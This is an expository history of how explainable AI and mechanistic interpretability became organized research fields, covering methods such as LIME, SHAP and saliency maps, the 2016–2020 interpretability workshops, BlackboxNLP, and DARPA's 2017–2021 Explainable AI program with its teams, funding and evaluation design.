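# How explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability became organized research fields

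## What interpretability research is and what counts as a founding event

Interpretability is the study of what machine-learning models compute and why they produce the outputs they do. Researchers have studied systems ranging from image classifiers and game-playing programs to large language models. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on giving understandable explanations of an AI system's decisions to the people who use it or are affected by those decisions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a neural network from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers that the network computes for a particular input). Explainable AI became organized first, largely through a US government funding program in the second half of the 2010s. Mechanistic interpretability followed from about 2020, mostly around teams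 at AI companies. How long each took to grow from scattered papers into a field with meetings, funding and courses depends partly on which event counts as its beginning.

### A classifier that was right for the wrong reason

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), begins with the point that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples, which leaves a very long list of unlabeled numbers. In a linear model, each input has one weight that applies in every case. A neural network is nonlinear, so an input can matter a great deal in one case and not at all in another. For example, the wheelhouse most affects the network's answer for some photographs of ships, and the sails or bow for others.

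Researchers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on examples kept back from training. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, showed that this can be badly misleading. They took two image classifiers, an older statistical type and a deep neural network, that both scored very well on a public collection of 9,963 photographs with categories such as "horse", "car" and "train". For each photograph, they calculated how much every pixel contributed to the decision. In the horse pictures, the neural network relied mainly on the horse and its rider, while the older model relied mainly on a small tag in the lower left corner naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out sharply weakened the older model's "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's.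 Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organizers and entrants of the image-recognition contest did not notice the tags for years. It also lists boats that the model recognized by the water and trains that it recognized by the rails.

Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. A commission of experts apparently vouched for him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) centers its account on a test that the psychologist Pfungst published in 1911, in which Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been reading the questioner's posture, which his correct answers did not reveal.

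The neural network in the 2019 comparison also had a fault, which was that it identified aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds at the edges of a picture to make it square. In aeroplane photographs, this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the fault when they inspected explanations for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only after a program had sorted the explanations into clusters. Even a method that explains single pictures can therefore leave a fault hidden if nobody looks at enough of them.

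### Ways of explaining a model

One response is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." But a linear model with thousands of weights is no easier to understand than a network. Many researchers also think that readable models are less accurate. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, present that trade-off in a graph they label "notional", meaning that it illustrates the idea and contains no measurements.

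Post-hoc explanation leaves the complicated model alone and builds an account of it from outside. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains one prediction at a time. It divides the input into pieces that a person can recognize, words in a text or patches in a photograph, and switches random subsets of them off. It runs the original model on each altered copy, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. Formally, the explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimizes

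$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the original model $f$ around the input $x$, $\pi_x$ supplies the weights for closeness, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. For text the penalty amounts to a cap on the number of words in the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of the held-out posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a separate set of web pages, split evenly between the two topics, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned-up text scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the version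 that generalized less well.

The husky example from the same paper is a different kind of evidence because it tested people's judgment of a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the classifier to label any animal on snow a wolf, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who suspected it was relying on snow rose from 12 to 25. LIME also works poorly when a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, because no small linear model will describe it well there.

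SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout. Take an invented model with two inputs, A and B, that predicts 10 when it has neither, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. If A comes first it adds 20, and if it comes after B it adds 40, so A's credit is the average, 30. The same sum gives B 20. The starting value and the two credits add up to 60, the actual prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations of this additive form only one meets three conditions at once:

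- the credits sum to the prediction;
- an absent input gets no credit;
- an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

With its usual settings, LIME breaks the first condition, the third, or both. Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation because the number of input combinations doubles with every added input. Practical versions therefore estimate the values, often by assuming that the inputs are independent of one another.

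A saliency map is a picture or score showing which parts of an input most affected the output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated the network's score for a class $c$ near a given image $I$ by a linear function, $S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b$, in which $w$ is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. A large derivative marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. The method takes little computation because a single backward pass through the network yields the whole map. Barez and colleagues list later criticisms of saliency maps, noting that different methods can give very different maps for the same prediction and that some give maps that hardly depend on the model's parameters. Even a reliable map doesn't show what the network does with the pixels it marks.

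In probing, a researcher takes the activations at one layer of a trained network and trains a small classifier on them to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) applied the idea layer by layer and reported that the classes become steadily easier to separate with depth. A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information, however, and poorly designed probes misled people. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a short history of the field's vocabulary, recall that many early probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

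Reverse-engineering tries to recover the steps of a network's computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal as finding "meaningful algorithms in the weights of neural networks". A feature is a property that a network represents internally, and a circuit is a set of connected features or components that carries out a computation. Olah and colleagues also proposed that similar features and circuits appear in different models. A standard example from language models is the induction head. Given the sequence A B A B A, some components find an earlier A, others retrieve what followed it, and the model predicts B. Researchers can test the steps in such an account by disabling a component and observing the output. Producing the account takes a lot of time and resources, however, and Barez and colleagues caution that a circuit may capture only part of the computation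 behind a behavior.

### Work before 2016

The earliest AI programs that reasoned by logical rules, including expert systems, could easily print a trace of their inferences. Gunning and Aha recall that many researchers tried to turn these traces into explanations, but this work disappointed for two reasons. A summary of a system's inner workings often did not help the user understand the result, and the systems were too brittle for real conditions. The first problem still exists, since a record can be complete and correct without explaining anything to its reader, as with the full list of a neural network's weights.

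Neural networks offered no trace of their reasoning, but researchers looked inside them early. Barez and colleagues go back to Minsky and Papert, who in 1969 worked out which functions certain simple networks could represent. In 1986 Hinton showed that a network can learn distributed representations, in which a concept is spread over several units, and that the units encoded recognizable features of the concepts. In 1991 Elman studied a small network that read sentences one word at a time. He used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to reduce its internal state to a few main directions, and followed how that state changed through the sentence. A year later Giles and colleagues extracted finite-state machines, simple devices that move between a fixed set of states, from similar networks. This was recognizably an attempt to recover an algorithm, nearly three decades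 before *Zoom In*.

Deep learning revived the question. In 2012 a deep network won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) objected that nobody could explain why the network did so well, which left researchers to improve it by trial and error. They picked one activation, set the rest of its layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, to produce a pattern of pixels. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures, the fourth to things like dog faces and the fifth to whole objects, though one fifth-layer feature responded to the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also used these pictures to find faults in the first two layers of the winning design, and the network they corrected classified images more accurately.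 In another test, they slid a grey square across images to see how the network's answer changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left its ball visible, the answer changed to "tennis ball".

Even these papers had forerunners. Zeiler and Fergus cite a 2009 method by Erhan and colleagues for generating the image that most activates a unit, and Simonyan and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Baehrens and others with a technique like their own. By 2015 other groups were already probing language representations. So the main ideas, apart from LIME and SHAP, existed before 2016. Barez and colleagues, who now count much of this work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, concede that it did not establish interpretability as a distinct area, and that vision and language researchers often worked separately.

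### "Explainable", "interpretable" and "mechanistic"

"Interpretable" is the loosest of the three words. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to describe an explanation that a particular audience can understand, so the same explanation may be interpretable to an engineer but not to a patient. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" for the whole effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, which is a more useful sense for a history. "Explainable" emphasizes the person receiving the explanation, which is why DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, preferred it to "interpretable" or "transparent" when naming its program. Explaining a decision to someone is a different goal from understanding the model that made it. A loan applicant may be well served by a clear account that reveals nothing about the model's internals, but she would have no use for a correct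 circuit diagram.

"Mechanistic" has caused the most trouble. Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four senses, and each gives the history a different starting point.

| Sense | What it takes in | Where a history would start |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations | The late 2010s, when language researchers began to intervene on internal components |
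| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights | 2013 with Zeiler and Fergus, or 1986 with Hinton |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever the method | 2020, with the term itself |
| Broad cultural | Any research in AI interpretability, especially on language models | About 2015–2016 for language models, decades earlier for AI in general |

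The definitions are Saphra and Wiegreffe's, but the dates are this report's inference from the history. The term has cultural senses because people came to use it for more than its original purpose. Chris Olah coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency maps. It then came to identify a community, many of whose members came from outside language research and shared their findings on blogs and forums. Researchers in computational linguistics had been publishing similar analyses of language models since about 2016. This older community is known as NLP interpretability, after "natural language processing". Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example of how the cultural use of the term affects what counts as mechanistic. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a prominent figure in the newer community, wrote a guide that classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not the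 paper to which he credited it.

The usage has not settled since. When Barez and colleagues set the scope of their 2026 survey, they require causal claims that rest on interventions, yet their formal definition a few pages later asks only that a researcher examine internal computations. (Saphra is an author of that survey too, so the two works are not fully independent on questions of terminology.)

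The narrow cultural sense is the practical one for dating institutions. Workshops, teams and training programs belong to communities rather than methods, and their founders chose the label themselves. Using this sense puts the start at about 2020 but makes the methods look newer than they are, so NLP interpretability needs its own place in the chronology.

### What counts as a milestone, and how to date it

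An institutional milestone is a datable event that gives a research area lasting organization by creating a recurring meeting, funding program, journal, permanent team, textbook, course or place in official policy. Papers do not qualify, however influential, so Zeiler and Fergus's work is excluded. A workshop with few attendees would count if it met again the following year.

Most milestones have several dates, and writers who disagree about a founding year are often citing different ones. The announcement is the day the organizers make a plan public. The start is the day the work, meeting or funding begins. The first public event is the first time outsiders can attend something or read a result, and the end is the day the activity closes. DARPA announced its program in 2016 and started it in May 2017, so both years appear in print and both are correct.

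This report dates each milestone from its start, because plans are sometimes delayed or abandoned. Companies seldom publish the day a research team forms, so for those teams the report uses the first public event, which gives only the latest possible start date. A journal that has since closed still counts as having helped to found a field, but not as one of the field's present institutions. Papers used as evidence take the date they first became public. For example, Zeiler and Fergus posted their paper in November 2013, though Barez and colleagues cite it as 2014.

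## The first workshops on human interpretability, 2016–2020

On 23 June 2016, Been Kim of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM ran the first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) in New York. It was part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Computer science workshops are usually one-day events attached to a larger conference, where researchers present short papers and unfinished work. WHI met again the following year and is probably the earliest recurring meeting devoted to interpretability under that name. An older series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning had reached its fifth edition by 2018, according to the workshop list of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, 2018), but explanation was only one of its concerns.

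### The five editions of WHI

The organizers of the 2016 ICML workshop considered it timely because advances in large-scale optimization and Bayesian inference had made black-box models possible (models whose workings their users cannot follow), and researchers were starting to use the same advances to build models that people can interpret (ICML, *All workshops at a glance*, 2016). The five invited speakers were the computer scientists Rich Caruana, Percy Liang and Hanna Wallach, the economist Susan Athey, and Jacob Feldman, a psychologist who studies how people learn concepts.

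Two other ICML workshops that day covered related topics, so people who would later meet under one label were already at the same conference, but in separate workshops. Chris Olah, who later coined "mechanistic interpretability", was an invited speaker at ICML's *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning*, where the suggested topics included visualizing a network's weights as features and finding which part of a network was responsible for an output. Liang also helped organize a workshop on reliable machine learning with two researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the long-term dangers of AI.

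The second WHI took place in Sydney on 10 August 2017 and the third in Stockholm on 14 July 2018. In 2019 the organizers combined the fourth WHI with a workshop on interactive data analysis to form ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019), held on 14 June. Interpretability had part of the afternoon, with an hour of contributed talks and a 75-minute discussion of a California bill on whether to release or detain people before trial. The next WHI, which was the fifth if the merged meeting is counted, took place on 17 July 2020, online because of the pandemic. It is the last known meeting, but the organizers don't appear to have announced an end to the series, so they may not have decided to stop that year.

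The calls for papers were broad. ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, which describes the 2017 edition, starts with people who use predictions to make decisions, such as doctors choosing a treatment, judges passing sentence and executives buying a company. The organizers wrote that the nature of a black-box model "offers little comfort to decision makers", however accurate the model is. They listed ten topics, including the psychology of concept learning, rule learning, causality and the interpretation of deep networks. The call from ICML (2020) kept all ten and added experience of deploying interpretability at scale, transparent models for auditing, and interdisciplinary work on transparency. That year the organizers particularly wanted papers on tools for lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals. The 2020 speakers included two specialists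 in law and an official of Singapore's financial regulator, whereas all five speakers in 2016 were academic or industrial researchers.

### What the participants worked on

The three founders edited *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), which contains 24 papers. Some authors built readable models. For example, Su, Wei, Varshney and Malioutov presented a method for learning short classification rules of the form "(A or B) and (C or D)". Others explained existing models. Hara and Hayashi approximated a large collection of decision trees with a much simpler model, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued for methods that, like their own LIME, work on any model. A few studied people. Das and colleagues asked volunteers to answer questions about blurred photographs by sharpening the parts they needed, and found that neural networks answering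 the same questions seemed to attend to different regions.

*Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) lists nine papers, and *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Weller, 2018) lists 17. Of these 26 papers, 13 are about post-hoc explanation, including tests of explanation methods, five are about readable models, and one is a study of users. The other seven cover matters such as definitions, arguments for transparency and a data set. A few titles could go in more than one group. Post-hoc work grew from three of the nine papers in 2017 to ten of the 17 in 2018.

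The only user study tested whether a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it. One is surprisingly few for a workshop on human interpretability, although some of the other papers may include a small user experiment. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg made a similar criticism of explainable AI in *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper they submitted to a different workshop. They suspected that social science had too little influence on the field, so they checked the reading list on that workshop's website. They called their survey "merely illustrative", but they thought its results were typical of the papers they knew.

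### Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim on undefined terms

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), one of the 24 papers in New York, Zachary Lipton complained that many researchers called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant. The paper offered no method, but it identified several reasons people wanted interpretability: to trust a model, learn about causes in the world, know whether the model would work under new conditions, get useful information from it, or check that its decisions were fair. A model can serve one of these purposes and fail another. For example, a very accurate model may deserve trust in routine use but reveal nothing about causes.

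Lipton then separated transparency, which is a property of the model itself, from post-hoc explanation. He divided transparency into three kinds:

- simulatability, which means that a person could work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time;
- decomposability, which means that every input, weight and intermediate step has an understandable meaning;
- algorithmic transparency, which means that researchers understand how the training procedure behaves, for example that it will reach a single best solution.

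By Lipton's standards, linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks. They do well on algorithmic transparency because their training is well understood. But a large linear model is not simulatable, and to match a network's accuracy it often needs inputs so heavily processed that they mean little to people, whereas a network usually takes raw pixels or words. Lipton was also wary of post-hoc explanations, because a system tuned to give explanations that people like may learn to give plausible but misleading ones. He compared this with university admissions, where officials have praised qualities such as "leadership" while discriminating by race or sex.

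Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and Been Kim took the complaint further in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They observed that researchers usually defended a claim of interpretability either by showing that a system was useful in some application, or by assuming that a type of model, such as a short list of rules, was interpretable and then optimizing within that type. Both approaches relied on readers to recognize interpretability when they saw it. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They added that many systems do not need it. Machines that sort letters by postal code, for example, need no explanation because their mistakes do little harm and engineers have tested them thoroughly.

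Kim and Doshi-Velez argued that explanations are useful when the formal statement of a problem leaves out something that matters. Kim gave an example in the slides for *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), an ICML tutorial based largely on their paper. Researchers in the 1990s built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models learned that patients who also had asthma were at lower risk. Doctors in fact regarded those patients as high-risk and treated them aggressively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Testing the models on held-out records could not reveal the problem, because those records came from the same hospitals and contained the same pattern.

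Doshi-Velez and Kim's remedy was to test explanations at three levels, which differ in cost and in how close they are to real use.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Specialists in the field | The real task, or close to it | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations |
| Human-grounded | Members of the public | A simplified task | People see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output |
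| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal measure that stands in for understanding | Researchers compare decision trees by their depth |

They argued that the lowest level makes sense only after experiments with people have shown that the formal measure tracks understanding, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment would be unethical. They also asked researchers to match their evidence to their claims, so anyone claiming to help doctors should run experiments with doctors.

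At a symposium in December 2017, Bernease Herman pointed out that people may prefer persuasive explanations of a model to accurate ones. Researchers who select explanations by what users like could therefore end up with ones that confirm users' expectations. Lipton's worry about admissions is similar. Herman's point suggests that experiments with people should measure whether they can predict the model's behavior, including its mistakes, rather than whether they find its explanations satisfying.

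The tests at WHI in 2018 were mostly functional tests, which are the easiest to run because they need no human participants. Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim blanked out the pixels that a saliency method ranked as most important in all the images, then retrained the network from scratch. Without retraining, accuracy might have fallen only because the altered images looked unlike anything the network had seen. If the ranking was right, accuracy should have dropped sharply. For several popular methods, it dropped no more than when they blanked out pixels at random. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that nearly identical inputs could get quite different explanations. Both tests gave negative results about methods that people were already using, which supports using functional tests as a first check.

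### Parallel meetings

Other conferences soon had their own meetings.

| Date | Meeting | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2016 | Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, at NIPS | Barcelona |
| 20 August 2017 | Workshop on Explainable AI, at IJCAI | Melbourne |
| 7 December 2017 | Symposium on Interpretable Machine Learning, at NIPS | Long Beach, California |
| 14–15 July 2018 | Workshop on Explainable AI | Stockholm |
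| 1 November 2018 | First BlackboxNLP workshop, at EMNLP | Brussels |
| July 2020 | "Interpretability and Analysis" track, at ACL | Online |

NIPS, now called NeurIPS, is the other leading conference on machine learning. Kim, who had helped organize the New York workshop, also organized the 2016 NIPS workshop in Barcelona, with Andrew Gordon Wilson and William Herlands. In NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the organizers of the 2017 symposium described an "explosion of interest" in interpreting what models learn. They held a moderated debate and launched a public challenge to create benchmarks for explainability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017) lists 25 papers from the symposium, on subjects including plant disease, the retina and medical insurance claims.

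The IJCAI series began three months after DARPA's Explainable AI program started work. David Aha, who later described that program with Gunning, was one of the workshop's organizers. The series had a different emphasis. In the 2018 announcement, preserved on the website of Amsterdam's logic institute as ILLC's *Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2018), the organizers gave the aim of explanation as improving the user's performance on a related task. They asked what kinds of interaction a system should support and how to measure the quality of an explanation, and they welcomed work on any AI technique. That year IJCAI grouped the workshop with WHI and the fairness series, all in Stockholm.

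Language researchers were largely missing from these meetings. None of the 26 WHI titles from 2017 and 2018 describes an analysis of a trained language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many of the computational linguists who did such work struggled to find an audience until Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Tal Linzen founded BlackboxNLP at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) sorted the participants' work by approach. Some participants systematically altered a network's input and measured the effect on its performance. Others tested whether they could decode linguistic knowledge from its internal representations, a method called probing, or changed its architecture to make it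 easier to explain. Some used simplified, artificial languages, where the researcher knows the exact rules that a network should learn.

In 2020 the ACL added an "Interpretability and Analysis" track to its main conference, with its own reviewers for full papers on the subject. This gave language interpretability a secure place in the regular program, which WHI never had at ICML. BlackboxNLP also continued, and in 2023 it hosted a panel on mechanistic interpretability.

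### What a workshop series provides

According to NeurIPS (2023), good workshops have helped to "crystallize common problems" and to contrast competing frameworks. Workshops also let researchers present work at an early stage. Lundberg and Lee gave one of the two prize talks at the Barcelona workshop, on an "unexpected unity" among explanation methods. They presented a version for tree ensembles at WHI in August 2017, and the full SHAP paper appeared at the main NIPS conference that December. Hooker and colleagues presented their test of saliency methods at WHI before it appeared at NeurIPS in 2019.

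However, WHI employed nobody and funded no research, and its organizers ran it alongside their jobs at IBM, Google, Cambridge and elsewhere. They also had to propose the workshop to the conference again each year. ICML's 2020 call described workshops as an "informal forum", and the organizers were responsible for finding speakers, publicizing the event and running it on the day. WHI was also not the only ICML workshop on interpretability in 2020. MLI4SD (2020), which covered interpretability for scientific discovery, invited contributions from fields as different as brain science and weather forecasting.

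WHI did not have an archive either. The workshop was non-archival, meaning that its papers did not count as formal publications, and its proceedings are a page of links to arXiv, a free preprint server. Authors can revise a preprint after the event, so a link may lead to a different version from the one presented. Hooker and colleagues presented their paper in Stockholm as "Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates", but the proceedings now list it as "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks", the title of the later conference version. By contrast, the ACL published the papers from the first BlackboxNLP meeting as *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018), a volume with its own ISBN, so anyone can still read and cite them in their original form.

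## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2015–2021

Unlike the organizers of the first interpretability workshops, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had research money to give out. From 2017 to 2021 it paid 12 teams to build AI systems that could explain themselves, study what makes an explanation good, and test the explanations on people. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), the program's manager, David Gunning, said that DARPA also liked technologies with civilian uses, but that there were "certainly significant defense needs for this".

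Gunning had two kinds of user in mind. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that searches huge collections of video and other data, and has to decide which are false alarms. An operator sends an autonomous vehicle, such as a drone, on missions and has to decide when to rely on it. Both need to know when to doubt the software, but they don't need to know in full how it works.

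### From the first plans to the last evaluation

DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues. In 2016, the agency issued an open call for proposals, a broad agency announcement titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2015 | DARPA formulates the program |
| 10 August 2016 | DARPA publishes the announcement |
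| 1 November 2016 | Deadline for proposals |
| May 2017 | Work starts, with a first meeting on 9–11 May |
| May 2017 to late 2018 | Phase 1 (18 months): teams demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choosing |
| Autumn 2018 | First formal evaluations |
| Late 2018 to May 2021 | Phase 2 (30 months): further rounds of development and evaluation |
| 2021 | The program ends |

The dates for the two phases are based on their planned lengths. The teams seem to have kept to the schedule at first. Gunning's 2017 program update slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give the dates of the first three meetings, and Gunning and Aha confirm that the autumn 2018 evaluations took place.

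Writers give different start years mostly because they count from different rows of this table. TechTalks put the launch in 2016, the year of the announcement. William Clancey, a cognitive scientist who worked on the program, dates it 2017–2021 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. Budget documents can add to the confusion because the US government's fiscal year 2017 began in October 2016. The end date is clearer, although *XAI*, a page that the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) posted in May 2022, still presented the program as a current project under DARPA's Matt Turek.

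Counted from the start of work, the program dates to May 2017. But DARPA was already planning it before the first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning met in June 2016, and it published its call for proposals seven weeks after the workshop. So the agency and the workshop's founders probably arrived at the subject independently.

### What the program cost

The best public figures for the program's funding come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), prepared for the agency's February 2018 budget request. It listed $11.09 million for Explainable AI in fiscal year 2017, $18.446 million for 2018 and $22 million for 2019, a total of about $51.5 million.

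Of these three figures, the one for fiscal year 2017 is the firmest, because that year was over when DARPA published it. Fiscal year 2018 was still under way, and the 2019 figure was a request that Congress could change. The exhibit gives no amounts for Explainable AI in 2020 or 2021 and no total cost. If spending had stayed at the 2019 level until May 2021, the whole program would have cost about $88 million, but spending may well have fallen as the teams finished.

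The day after the announcement, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told prospective bidders to expect about 8 to 12 developer teams, each receiving $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA eventually chose 11 teams, which implies $8.8 million to $22 million a year, and the budgets for 2018 and 2019 are in the upper part of that range. Based on this one independent check, $51.5 million is a reasonable figure for the first three fiscal years, but any total for the whole program needs its own source.

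DARPA funded the program from its applied research account, which pays for work toward a recognized and specific need. It offered contracts and similar agreements rather than grants. Each team had to report its progress and spending every month, host a visit from DARPA at least once a year, and hand over its software with the source code. Teams could still publish, since the agency expected much of the work to count as fundamental research. Much of the software later went into a public collection, the XAITK toolkit.

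### Eleven developer teams and three strategies

Gunning and Aha describe two "challenge problem areas". In data analytics, a system classifies events in video, images and text, and an analyst decides which results to pursue. In autonomy, a system learns to act in a simulated environment through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. An operator then decides how to use the system. Three of the 11 developer teams worked on both areas, three on autonomy alone and five on data analytics alone.

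| Team leader | Area | Approach | Early test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Deep networks, with further networks to explain them | Driving, the game StarCraft II, questions about images |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | A causal model built from experiments on a trained system | Atari games, pedestrian detection |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Graphs that break scenes and actions into parts | Robots in virtual reality, networks of video cameras |
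| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Programs that leave some choices to deep networks | Strategy games |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Autonomy | A model of human cognition on top of a learned controller | Simulated drone flights |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | New methods for explainable reinforcement learning | Simulated driving, service robots, the electrical grid |
| SRI International | Data analytics | Networks that display the evidence for an answer | Questions about images and films |
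| Raytheon BBN | Data analytics | Labels for the concepts that single neurons respond to | Questions about images |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Data analytics | Probabilistic logic models in place of deep networks | Cooking and laboratory videos |
| Texas A&M University | Data analytics | Simple models that imitate deep ones | Social media, news and images |
| Rutgers University | Data analytics | Training examples chosen to teach the user | Images and text |

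Most of the teams were partnerships. Raytheon BBN, for example, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin. Gunning had asked each team to include a machine learning group and a human-computer interaction group, because DARPA wanted the explainable model and its user interface to be developed together.

DARPA suggested three strategies for making models explainable. Deep explanation changes a deep network, or how it learns, so that its internal features are easier to explain. It also includes training a second network to write explanations, much as other networks caption photographs. Such a network might label a bird a downy woodpecker and mention its black and white plumage and the red spot on its crown. The interpretable models strategy uses techniques that learn a more structured model, such as a list of rules or a model of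 causes and effects. Model induction treats any trained model as a black box and experiments on it to infer a simpler approximation, as in DARPA's example, LIME.

Deep explanation attracted the most interest. In 2017, Gunning listed six of the 11 teams under it, including some that combined it with another strategy. There were so many because DARPA thought deep learning was prominent enough to warrant several approaches.

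The first and third strategies allowed explanations that sounded right but were wrong. DARPA wrote that the caption-writing network could produce explanations without identifying the features that the original network used. A caption might correctly mention the woodpecker's red crown, for example, when the original network had recognized the bird by the tree trunk behind it. DARPA also suggested that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning. In New York that summer, Lipton had raised the same concern about plausible but misleading explanations. DARPA addressed the concern by testing whether explanations helped people predict and use the system.

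### The psychology team and the four test conditions

The twelfth team studied explanation itself. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) led it, with researchers from the company MacroCognition and Michigan Technological University. DARPA asked the team for a summary of psychological theories of explanation, which appeared in 2019, and then a computational model that could predict how well a system's explanations would work. The other program papers on Clancey's list are mostly conceptual models and advice on measurement. None of the titles describes a working predictor of explanation quality, but the list covers only his own contributions.

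The team's most useful product was probably a diagram of how explanations work, which the evaluators used to decide what to measure. In the diagram, an explanation changes the user's mental model, or idea of how the system behaves. A better mental model should improve performance on the task and lead to appropriate trust, so that the user relies on the system where it is reliable and overrides it where it isn't.

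The Naval Research Laboratory, a government laboratory with no system of its own in the competition, acted as evaluator. With IHMC's help it gave the developers a template for their experiments, which Gunning and Aha describe as having four conditions:

- no explanation, in which people use the team's system but see none of its explanations;
- explanation, in which the system explains every recommendation, decision or action;
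- partial explanation, in which the system gives only some of its explanations, to find out which features matter;
- control, in which people use a leading system that cannot explain itself.

The first two conditions differ only in whether the user sees explanations, so comparing them measures the effect of the explanations. Comparing a team's system with the control shows whether users do better with it than with an ordinary black box. They might do worse even if the explanations help, because the team may have accepted a less accurate model to make its system explainable.

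The measures followed the steps in IHMC's diagram. Users rated how complete, useful and satisfying the explanations were. To test users' mental models, the evaluators asked them to predict what the system would do in new situations. They measured task performance by how well users did the job the system was meant to support, and trust by whether users knew when to accept its recommendations and when not to. Separately, the evaluators checked each explanation against criteria for a good explanation and measured the accuracy of the underlying model.

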